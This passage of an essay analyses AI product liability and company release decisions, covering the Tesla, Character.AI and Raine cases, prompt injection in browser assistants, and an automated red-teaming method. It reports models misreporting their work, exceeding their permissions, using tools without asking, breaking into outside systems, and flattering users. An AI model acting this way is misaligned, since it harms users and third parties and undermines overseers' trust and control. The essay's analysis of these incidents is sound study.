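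The main dangers of this product are theft and leaks, and their victims will mostly have to rely on contract, negligence or data-protection law. The directive is much more useful to someone injured by a self-driving car. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* makes the same contrast between an autonomous vehicle that hurts people and a language model that gives bad career advice.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help victims of AI prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to bring such rules back. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". But product liability already covers exploding chargers, so the case for new rules is stronger for harms such as an emptied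 bank account.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup systems, and must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model err, which the article calls adversarial examples. The article does not set a maximum failure rate.

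These duties have been postponed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the eight listed areas of high-risk use, such as employment and education (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Systems built into products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery, have until August 2028.

After those dates, a breach of Article 15 should help a claimant prove a defect, because the court will presume a defect when a product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent the damage she suffered. Suppose a machine-learning system controls a factory robot, and a sticker on a box makes the robot swing its arm into a worker. If the maker took no measures against altered images, the worker could rely on the breach and would not have to show what the public expects of robots. The maker could still try to prove its product was safe enough.

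The breach is hard to prove because an appropriate level of robustness is almost as vague a standard as the safety people are entitled to expect. A maker that omitted every defence would lose, but one whose model was still weak after training against attacks would have a respectable argument. A logging failure may be easier to prove. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events, and under the directive's recitals the absence of legally required logs can itself lead to a presumption of defect.

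A general browser assistant is probably not high-risk, because the Act lists high-risk systems by their purpose, and paying household bills isn't on the list. The same software would be high-risk if its maker sold it for screening job applications. Even then, a rejected candidate could rarely claim under product liability law, because losing the chance of a job is neither an injury nor damage to property.

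### An alternative design when nobody has a fix

American product liability law varies by state. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, calls a design defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant usually has to propose the alternative and show that it was practical at the time of sale. Courts then compare the two designs for safety, cost, usefulness and appeal to buyers. This comparison looks much like the Hand formula for negligence, so American liability for design defects is less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests.

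No alternative model would have been immune to prompt injection. But the Restatement requires only that the alternative reduce the risk, and a claimant could propose the same assistant with fewer powers. The company would answer that an assistant that can't pay new recipients is a different and inferior product, and that the law doesn't require it to sell something else.

The Restatement illustrates this problem with a toy gun that fires hard pellets. Guns that fire soft pellets or water may be reasonable alternatives. But if buyers care so much about realism that a court considers only guns that fire hard pellets, there is no reasonable alternative, because all of them can injure a child. The result depends on how broadly the court defines the product.

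A fair way to define a product is by what buyers do with it. Suppose that 95 of every 100 bills an AI assistant pays go to companies the user has paid before. A version limited to approved recipients would be an alternative design of the same product, because it would do nearly everything people bought the assistant for, and users would only have to approve the recipient for the other 5 bills. If someone sold an assistant specifically for sending money to strangers, the same limit would defeat its purpose, and the claimant would have to argue that nobody should sell such a product at all.

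American courts rarely accept that argument. The Restatement allows liability without a safer alternative when a design is very dangerous and has hardly any value. In *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), a man had dived into a swimming pool with a slippery vinyl bottom, and New Jersey's highest court allowed a jury to find the pool defective even if no safer lining existed. The court reasoned that some products are too dangerous for what they offer. The state's legislature later narrowed the rule. Such liability seems right in principle, because a design can't become acceptable merely because every version of it is dangerous. But it should remain an exception, since a jury that hears one terrible story is badly placed to judge a product's value to millions of other people.

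Not all states require claimants to prove that a safer alternative design was available. Florida's supreme court rejected the requirement in 2015 and lets claimants argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California also allows that argument, and has an alternative test under which the defendant must prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks. The three best-known lawsuits about machine-learning systems arose in these two states, so they are weak evidence of how courts would rule in states that require this proof.

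### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida. It hit a parked car and the two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was looking for it.

The claimants alleged that Tesla knew Autopilot was designed for motorways but let drivers switch it on elsewhere, and that it did too little to check that they were watching the road. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, American accident investigators had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replied that the driver alone was to blame. He had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

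In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. It assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to the driver. The jury set total compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, leaving Tesla to appeal.

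The jury could find Tesla liable without believing that every error in a car's vision system can be fixed. A map and ordinary code can stop Autopilot from switching on at that junction, though this would have made the product less capable. But juries don't explain their reasoning, so nobody can say how much weight this argument carried. Under the European directive, the driver's share of the fault would not have reduced what Tesla owed the victims.

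### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. She alleged that the company knew its humanlike characters were dangerous for children and released them without adequate safeguards. She also sued Google and the company's two founders. The defendants denied liability and argued, among other things, that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output.

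In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. A judge deciding whether a case may proceed assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so her ruling was not a finding that the app was defective or caused the death.

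The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. The ruling remains useful to other claimants because it separates a chatbot's design from its words, but no jury tested the allegations. That separation is also hard to maintain in a machine-learning system. An age check is clearly part of the design, but a tendency to encourage a distressed child comes from training and appears only in what the system writes.

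### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discussed methods with him over several months, that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages but no one intervened, and that the company cut short safety testing to launch the model, GPT-4o, sooner. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

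OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This is good evidence that the failure mode exists, but it doesn't show what the company knew when it released GPT-4o in May 2024, or that this failure caused Adam's death. OpenAI denied liability in its formal answer in November 2025, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use, that he had been at risk before he used the product, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

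No court had made findings on these competing accounts when OpenAI filed its answer. If the case reaches a jury, the question of alternatives will differ from the one about prompt injection. OpenAI could not guarantee that a model would respond well to every person in distress, but it could end a conversation, limit its length or alert a parent. Each of these measures would have drawbacks for other users, some of whom may find it easier to confide in a chatbot than in anyone they know.

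### Warnings in place of a safer design

In American law, a warning generally isn't enough when a reasonable redesign would remove the danger. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to fit a tyre to a wheel of the wrong size, despite a prominent warning label with a picture of a worker being thrown into the air. The tyre exploded and injured him. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld a verdict against the manufacturer, because a safer design was available and a warning does not excuse failing to use it. Manufacturers can foresee that people will forget warnings and get distracted.

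The older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which some states still follow, was more favorable to makers. Under it, a seller could assume that people would read and obey a warning, and a product that was safe when used as directed was not defective. Even that rule would not help the browser company much, because the only instruction that would keep users safe on a hostile page is not to use the assistant.

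European law leads to a result similar to the Texas court's. Under the directive's recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A warning can still affect what the public is entitled to expect, because a court considers the product's presentation among other circumstances. A warning that a summarising tool may be misled by the pages it reads describes what the product does, whereas a warning that a bill-paying tool may pay someone else's bills describes a defect.

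### Beta labels and advice to keep watching

Companies often call a risky product a "beta" or a "preview". The Cyber Resilience Act has a narrow exception for test versions, but the Product Liability Directive has none. It covers any product supplied in the course of a business, paid or free, and a public preview that attracts future subscribers is surely part of a business. In America, such a label may lower an ordinary consumer's expectations. Tesla called Autopilot's steering function a beta in 2019, but the Miami verdict still went against the company.

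People also learn very little about the risk from the word "beta". A user who sees it may expect crashes or an ugly menu, but not that a stranger could get into her email. If the rest of the advertising shows the assistant running a household while the owner plays with her children, a court should give that advertising more weight than the small grey label.

Makers also advise users to supervise the assistant. Suppose one page in 1,000 is hostile and the assistant obeys one hostile page in 100, so it is hijacked once every 100,000 pages. A user who checked each page for five seconds would spend about 139 hours checking for each hijacking. Almost nobody will do this, and anyone who did would have no reason to own the assistant. She might still miss the hijacking, because the instruction is hidden and the assistant can send an email in a second. Under the directive, a lapse of concentration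 is foreseeable behaviour, so the maker has to design for a user who has stopped watching.

Supervision works when the maker concentrates it on a few important moments. A user who approves two new payment recipients a month can reasonably read each request, if it shows who will get the money and why. This supervision is part of the design, and the maker can test how often users make mistakes.

### The case for informed choice

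Adults may ride motorcycles, climb mountains and agree to operations that might kill them. Someone who understands what a browser assistant can do wrong may reasonably want it anyway, and a rule that takes it off the market puts a lawyer's caution ahead of her judgement. The argument is strongest for people with few other options. A blind user who must ask a relative to read her bank letters aloud already gives up some privacy every week, and may prefer a small risk from strangers.

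American law makes some allowance for this. The older Restatement recognises that some products are unavoidably unsafe but worth having. Its example is the early rabies vaccine, which could cause serious harm but protected people against a fatal disease. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives adequate warning. Courts have applied the idea mainly to drugs and medical devices. A learned system that detected cancers other methods miss might deserve similar treatment despite a flaw that nobody could remove. It is hard to make that case for a system that pays the electricity bill. The exception also never covered risks that the maker could have designed out.

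Users can make an informed choice only if the company tells them the facts that would change their minds. The warning "AI can make mistakes" applies to every product in the field, so it doesn't help users judge this one. A useful notice would include the failure rate from the company's own tests and a warning that a hijacking could cost the user money if payments are switched on. The company should leave payments off until the user asks for them and keep the rest of the assistant working if the user declines, because someone who must accept every capability to get a summary hasn't chosen those capabilities.

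Even a well-informed user keeps her legal rights under the directive, which forbids contract terms that exclude liability to an injured person. She is still free to use the product, but the maker can't require her to bear the cost of its defects as a condition of sale, so the rule is less paternalistic than it may look. It may slightly raise the price she pays.

A user's consent also covers only the risks that are hers to accept. The driver in Key Largo had accepted Tesla's terms and seen its warnings, but the couple standing beside the parked car had not. Similarly, a doctor who writes to a patient has not agreed that the patient's AI assistant may show the letter to someone who hid an instruction on a recipe page. The company can't practically ask permission from everyone who might email a user, so it has to protect them through the design, even when its users would accept the risk.

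## Why companies have held consumer products back

Keeping a product off the market until it is safer can also protect people who never agreed to the risk. Since 2019, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic have all delayed, restricted or cancelled AI systems, and OpenAI and Google have also released systems despite clear warnings. The companies often explain these decisions with the words "safe" and "responsible", which can cover different reasons.

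### Five reasons for waiting

The browser company could have several reasons to postpone its assistant. It may believe that it owes protection to everyone a hijacking could hurt, including people who are not its customers. It may fear that customers will misuse a working product to harm others, for example by writing thousands of fraudulent emails. The assistant may work poorly. The executives may fear embarrassment, or the lawyers may expect lawsuits and fines.

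One flaw often supplies several of these reasons, so companies and reporters tend to treat them as one. But some flaws supply only one reason. If a hijacked assistant leaks a friend's letter and nobody can trace the leak, the company has failed in a duty but has little to fear from the press or the courts. If the assistant gives a ridiculous answer during a televised demonstration, the company may be badly hurt, but nobody else is. If it gives up on one hotel booking in five, customers will grumble and book the room themselves. A company that cares only about its reputation will therefore fix the flaw that embarrassed it on television but not the one that leaked the letter.

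A company's sense of duty and its fear of misuse overlap, since misuse has victims and the company may think it owes them protection. The two concerns still require different measures. Checking customers' identities can keep out some fraudsters, but it doesn't protect an honest customer whose assistant follows malicious instructions on a web page.

### Fear of misuse: GPT-2 and Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to publish it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as misleading news articles, impersonation, faked posts and spam. The company published only a smaller version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size.

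OpenAI also listed ordinary flaws in GPT-2. The model repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason and sometimes described fires burning under water. Even on familiar topics, only about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's stated concern in withholding the model was the successful attempts rather than these flaws, because a propagandist can discard the bad drafts.

OpenAI called its decision to hold back the larger versions of GPT-2 an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that other researchers could build the same model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. The next version had 345 million parameters, and research partners received the two largest. OpenAI chose that size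 after considering how easily the model produced convincing text, how soon others would copy it, and what people had done with the smaller one. It had good reason to go slowly, because anyone who downloaded GPT-2 could keep it, so OpenAI could not withdraw it the way a company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers.

Some researchers suspected that OpenAI withheld its full language model as a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision against the argument that Photoshop had already made fakery possible, replying that fake media had never been so easy to generate. OpenAI could have been sincerely worried and also enjoyed the publicity. But it would hardly have needed months of follow-up research with outside partners if it only wanted attention, so its stated reason seems at least partly true.

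OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. A few months earlier, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, it had found no malicious uses of the versions already available, and it knew of five other groups that had reproduced the complete model. The lack of malicious uses is weak evidence that the danger was small, because OpenAI's partners had also found that GPT-2's writing could be as credible as New York Times articles and very difficult to detect. A competent propagandist might well have gone unnoticed. The five reproductions are stronger evidence that withholding the model could only have delayed access to it briefly.

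Anthropic gave a similar reason in April 2026 when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in other people's software. The danger again came from what the model did well. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including companies that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair their products before attackers had comparable tools. This delay had a more definite purpose than OpenAI's, because a software company can use a few months to fix a security hole permanently, while there is no comparable way to protect the public from convincing lies. Anthropic also kept the model on servers it controlled, so it could enforce the restriction.

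Cost and publicity are possible alternative explanations here too. Large models are expensive to run, so a company short of computing power has a reason to ration them. Calling a product "too dangerous to sell" also flatters it, and large customers may later buy it. The danger could be real even if these explanations are true. Anthropic announced successors under the same name in June and November 2026.

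### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer, started it as a side project called Meena, and his team later renamed it LaMDA. Its known flaws included biased answers and invented facts. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business, describes several attempts to release it. People who knew about the decision to hold it back gave different explanations.

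The team wanted to give the chatbot at least a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman cited the large gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that people can use safely every day. Current and former employees said executives feared harm to the company's reputation and to search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue. In 2022 Google considered a release at its annual conference but dropped the idea, according to the engineer Blake Lemoine, when his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company.

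Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, came closest to stating a duty in November 2022. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that he said it would not be "responsible" for Google to lead the way in letting people mass-produce material without any controls. His statement is partly a worry about misuse, but it is also a claim about how Google ought to behave, and it doesn't mention any disadvantage to the company.

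OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks later, and Google's employees asked their executives why the company had fallen behind. Jeff Dean, then head of AI, answered that such models "can make stuff up", for example by telling people that elephants lay the largest eggs, according to 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022). In The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, he and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, explain that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". They mentioned only the harm to Google, but it would be unfair to call their concern purely selfish. Google has a reputation for accurate answers because people rely on them, so a chatbot that damaged that reputation would often harm users too.

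In the same month, Google's leadership declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. On 6 February 2023, *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, and promised that its answers would meet "a high bar for quality, safety, and groundedness" (*Google releases ChatGPT rival AI 'Bard' to early testers*, Bloomberg, 2023). Google opened Bard to the public in March.

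*Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, reports that Google scored products on their readiness in several categories. At a meeting in December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, suggested that a fairness score of 80 or 85 percent might be enough for a launch, though child safety still had to reach 100. One employee testing Bard found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another found that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. Nearly 7,000 people saw an internal request not to launch. According to people familiar with the matter, Gennai then overruled her team's assessment that Bard was not ready. Gennai said that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who chose a "limited experimental launch" with better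 safeguards and disclaimers.

Bard's most expensive mistake was much less dangerous. In a promotional video, it credited the James Webb Space Telescope with a first achieved by an older telescope in Chile. Shares in Google's parent company fell 8% after Reuters reported the error, a loss of around $100 billion according to Fortune (2023). The diving advice could have killed someone, but it cost Google nothing while it stayed inside the company. Fear for its reputation therefore gives a company a much stronger incentive to check its demonstrations than to check the diving advice its product gives.

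The known flaw persisted from December to March. In April, Pichai told an interviewer that "no one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem", as Murray (2023) reports, and Google added a button for checking Bard's answers in ordinary search. The safeguards may have improved, and Google could by then observe how the public reacted to ChatGPT, but the largest change was a competitor's launch. Employees told Bloomberg that the leadership expected the public to forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. If that is right, concern for its reputation gave Google a reason to wait while it was ahead and to hurry once it had fallen behind. A duty to the person who asks about diving would not have reversed because a competitor had launched.

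Frustrated by Google's refusals, De Freitas and his colleague Noam Shazeer left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which Megan Garcia later sued over her son's death. Their departure shows how a cautious company can lose both the product and any say over how somebody else releases it. The lawsuit ended in a settlement, so it doesn't prove that Google was right to hold back.

### Quality, and a guess about security: Siri

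In June 2024 Apple announced a new version of Siri, the assistant on its phones, that would search the owner's messages and emails for answers and carry out tasks inside apps. In March 2025 it postponed these features, saying only that they were taking longer than expected. In June 2025 Apple's head of marketing, Greg Joswiak, told the Wall Street Journal that the company would have disappointed customers more by shipping something with an unacceptable error rate than by delaying. Its head of software, Craig Federighi, said that the new Siri worked but not reliably enough.

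These reasons concern quality, which can matter a great deal to users, since an assistant that misreads a flight time may leave somebody's mother waiting at the airport. But Joswiak compared only two ways of disappointing customers and left out the people who write to those customers.

Shortly after the postponement, Simon Willison, the programmer who later criticised Anthropic's browser extension, guessed that Apple was worried about prompt injection, because a Siri that reads strangers' messages, knows private information and can act in apps would be an attractive target. He had no inside information, and Apple's executives did not confirm his guess. The planned product did have the same dangerous combination of powers as the browser assistant, but the unreliability that Apple admitted is enough on its own to explain the delay.

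Apple had advertised the new Siri to sell phones, and buyers sued for false advertising within weeks of its postponement. They sued over the feature's absence rather than its safety, so the announcement had given Apple a legal reason to ship early. A company can stay free to delay a feature by testing it before advertising it. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that a more personalised Siri would arrive that year, running on Apple models based on Google's Gemini.

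### A failed test of obedience: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and cancelled it on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's testers saw more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests GPT-6.1 Astra gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model used outside tools and services without asking.

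Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. Both faults make a product worse for its users, and they are also dangerous to outsiders. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and into Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI also found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing sites. So the company had seen that this kind of model could harm people who never agreed to its presence. Jain comes close to describing a duty, but she refers to OpenAI's own standard and never quite says to whom the company owes it.

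OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight, and it was preparing to go public. Another break-in would have hurt it in court and with investors. On the other hand, the cancellation came just before OpenAI's developer conference, where a new model would have been the obvious attraction. The company's willingness to give that up makes its stated reason easier to believe.

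The delay lasted only seven weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a few days before Anthropic's planned stock-market debut. OpenAI had said that it would keep the same underlying model for later versions, look for the cause of the bad behaviour and reward correct behaviour in training. It had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Seven weeks may be long enough to correct a fault introduced late in training, but Bloomberg's article mostly describes better slides, documents and spreadsheets, which do not show whether the model is obedient.

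### Releasing with an unsolved flaw: Atlas

Anthropic and OpenAI both faced prompt injection, a known flaw, in their browser assistants, but they made different decisions about release. In August 2025, Anthropic limited its browser pilot to 1,000 subscribers. Two months later, OpenAI launched its Atlas browser and offered the assistant in it to paying customers generally, though it called that mode a preview. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief security officer, Dane Stuckey, publicly described prompt injection as an unsolved problem.

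Researchers soon found ways to attack the assistant. Fortune reports that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or behind a clipboard link could change what it did. In December, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be "solved", but defended the product as useful and said that "being clear-eyed about that tradeoff is part of building responsibly". It promised to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. That promise leaves open how much danger is acceptable in the meantime.

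The same article describes how OpenAI searches for new attacks by training a language model to act as the attacker. The attacker proposes a hidden instruction, a simulator shows how the browser assistant would respond, and the attacker revises the instruction several times. The attacker can also read the assistant's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. This method found attacks that OpenAI's human testers had missed and outside researchers had not reported. OpenAI then retrained the assistant against them and sent the new version to every Atlas user.

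This is good security work, but it weakens a common argument for launching early, that only real use exposes the flaws. OpenAI found these attacks with its own model in a simulator, so in principle it could have found them without exposing anyone's mailbox. The method may not have been ready in October. Perplexity was already selling a browser with an assistant, so fear of falling behind is another obvious explanation for the timing, though OpenAI did not give it as a reason.

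### When users like the flaw: GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

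Whether OpenAI knew about the flaw depends on what counts as knowing. Its staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Before the launch, some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not name flattery as the problem, and the launch process included no test for it. A test is easy to imagine, such as describing a terrible business plan in a proud tone to see whether the model praises it. The flaw therefore seems closest to one that a competent firm would have found.

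OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the new model, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI launched the model based on that trial and later called the decision "the wrong call". The trial was a poor check for excessive eagerness to please, because people tend to like being flattered. The training had the same weakness, since the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

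OpenAI described the model's flattery as unintended, and its quick retreat supports that, even though flattery brings people back. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements look good. Seventeen months later it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over faults of this kind. That was consistent with the promise, though it doesn't prove that the promise caused the cancellation.

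### How often duty was the stated reason

| Case | Known flaw or danger | Decision | Main reason given at the time | Duty to the people exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Convincing false text | Staged release over nine months | Misuse | Implied |
| LaMDA (to 2022) | Bias and invented facts | Withheld, until Bard | Safety and fairness standards, quality, reputation | Partly |
| Siri (2025) | Too many errors | Postponed | Quality | No |
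| Mythos Preview (2026) | Skill at attacking software | Selected organisations only | Misuse | Implied |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Exceeding its permission, misreporting its work | Cancelled | The company's safety standard | Partly |
| Atlas (2025) | Prompt injection | Released | Usefulness, with safeguards | No |
| GPT-4o update (2025) | Flattery | Released, then withdrawn | Users liked it in a trial | Only afterwards |

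In the five cases of restraint, no company plainly said that it owed the people exposed a safer product. Google came close when Ghahramani spoke of what would be responsible, as did OpenAI when it held GPT-6.1 Astra to a standard meant for models that reach users. With GPT-2 and Mythos Preview, the companies wanted to prevent harm to third parties, which can be read as implying a duty, but they described a danger more than an obligation. The clearest statement of duty in all seven cases came after a careless release, when OpenAI wrote of GPT-4o that because so many people depend on one system for guidance, "we have a responsibility to adjust accordingly".

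No company gave legal exposure as its main reason in any of these cases. An executive who said publicly that a product might get the company sued would be helping future plaintiffs, so we can learn little from the public statements about how much legal advice influenced the decisions.

Public statements are poor evidence of motive for other reasons too. Press officers choose the explanation that sounds best, and "we want to get this right" sounds better than "our advertising revenue is at risk". Executives who make a decision together may also each have a different motive. These seven cases are not a fair sample either, since they are famous partly because the companies talked about them. A firm that drops a dangerous product from a sense of duty without announcing it would not appear in the table, so duty may be a more common reason than the table suggests.

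Internal records are better evidence of a company's reasons than its public statements. The public learned of the warnings about Bard only because employees showed reporters their messages. Without them, the launch would look like the cautious experiment Google announced. It also helps to look at decisions where a company's reasons conflicted. Google set aside its concern about invented answers once a rival had launched, and OpenAI cancelled a model just before its own conference. Each decision shows which consideration prevailed when it was hard to satisfy both, though not what anyone was thinking.

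## Whether a duty of care justifies slower release

Companies seldom gave a duty to the people exposed as their reason for holding a product back, but it may still be a good reason. The argument from that duty has four premises:

1. The developer knows that release will expose people to a certain kind of harm.
2. Those people cannot reasonably protect themselves.
3. The developer would use the time before release to reduce the harm.
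4. Delay costs less than the harm it prevents, or its costs are of a kind that nobody may trade against that harm.

If all four are true, release should wait. Delay is then a precaution like any other in the Hand formula, and most of its burden is the benefit that people go without. Courts usually ask whether a company should have added a safeguard, not whether it should have waited, but if the safeguard takes six months to build, a company that should have added it should also have waited.

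### What the developer knows and who is exposed

The company with the browser assistant has only estimated a hijacking rate, so it doesn't know how many people will be harmed. But it does know that some will be, because even the lowest rate compatible with its test would mean about 3,000 hijackings in a million encounters with hostile pages.

Most consumers can't protect themselves from hidden instructions because they can't see them, and the people who write to those consumers are even less able to protect themselves. A business with a security team can log what the assistant reads and restrict where it sends data. That is a reasonable argument for releasing to such businesses first, although the people who write to them still depend on the security team doing its job.

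### Waiting for a repair that may never come

Delaying a release reduces harm only if someone works on the flaw in the meantime. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 of the company's product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. These measures are better evidence that a company is fixing flaws than a new launch date, which it can announce while the same people keep adding features.

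A company can delay release to make prompt injection less likely to succeed without waiting for a complete fix, which may never come. The usual objection, that the company would wait forever, holds only if it demands a rate of zero. Suppose each three months of work halves the assistant's hijacking rate, starting from 1 in 100. The first delay prevents 5,000 hijackings in every later million encounters, the second 2,500 and the third 1,250. Eventually the hijackings prevented no longer justify another three months' delay, and the company can release the product with the flaw still present.

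The objection is much stronger once progress stops. The company has already tried every defence it knows, so unless it expects new ones soon, waiting another year would only give users the same assistant later. Premise (3) is then false, and the company's duty is instead to limit what the assistant may do.

In June 2026, Anthropic released its model Mythos 5 with safeguards, under the name Fable, instead of delaying the release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company judged the model too great a cyber risk to release without them. The newsletter points out that the safeguards protect the public only if users can't easily talk the model out of them. A browser company is in an easier position because it can limit payments in ordinary code.

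### Flaws that appear only in use

OpenAI has long defended gradual deployment. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it argued that no amount of laboratory testing can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. It therefore releases new systems to gradually larger groups, improves them with what it learns, and gives society time to adjust. If this is right, some harms can't be reduced before release because nobody will have discovered their causes.

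The doctrine is a good argument for staged release. Suppose an undiscovered flaw harms 1 user in 10,000 each month, and the company needs a month to notice the harm and fix the flaw. If ten million people get the product on the first day, about 1,000 of them will be harmed before the fix. If the company starts with 1,000 users and expands to 10,000 after one month and 100,000 after two, about 11 people will be harmed by the end of the third month, and the company will very probably have heard from one of them by then.

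Staged release works only for harm that somebody notices. If an assistant leaks letters and nobody traces the leaks, each stage will appear safe and the company will keep widening access. Small trials also attract few criminals, since 1,000 volunteers offer little to steal. A pilot with no reported harm is therefore fairly good evidence about accidents but poor evidence about attacks. The company should hire people to attack the system at every stage instead of waiting for real attackers.

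A more basic complaint is that gradual deployment means testing on the public. In medical research, participants learn about the risks and may leave at any time, and an independent committee must approve the trial. Someone who downloads a browser has usually agreed only to a page of terms. A developer that wants to learn from its users should accept conditions closer to the researcher's by telling users what it is still trying to find out, compensating those it harms, and deciding in advance what failure rate would make it withdraw the product.

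It should also let an outsider see the results. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from three organisations "employee-like access" to its models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls this an excellent commitment but thinks the companies have not fully kept it, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

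None of these conditions protects the people who write to the volunteers. Early stages should therefore leave out the powers that endanger those people, and a developer's need for data doesn't justify including those powers.

### RAND's model of driverless cars

Delay also withholds benefits, and for some products this can lead to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the American research organisation RAND, studied one such product, driverless cars, in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They wanted to help policymakers decide when to allow these cars on the road, as RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* explains.

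RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, by Kalra and Groves, models road deaths under different rules for releasing driverless cars. One rule lets consumers have the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver. The stricter rules wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Nobody knew when such cars would arrive, how quickly people would adopt them or how fast they would improve, so Kalra and Groves varied all three across 500 scenarios.

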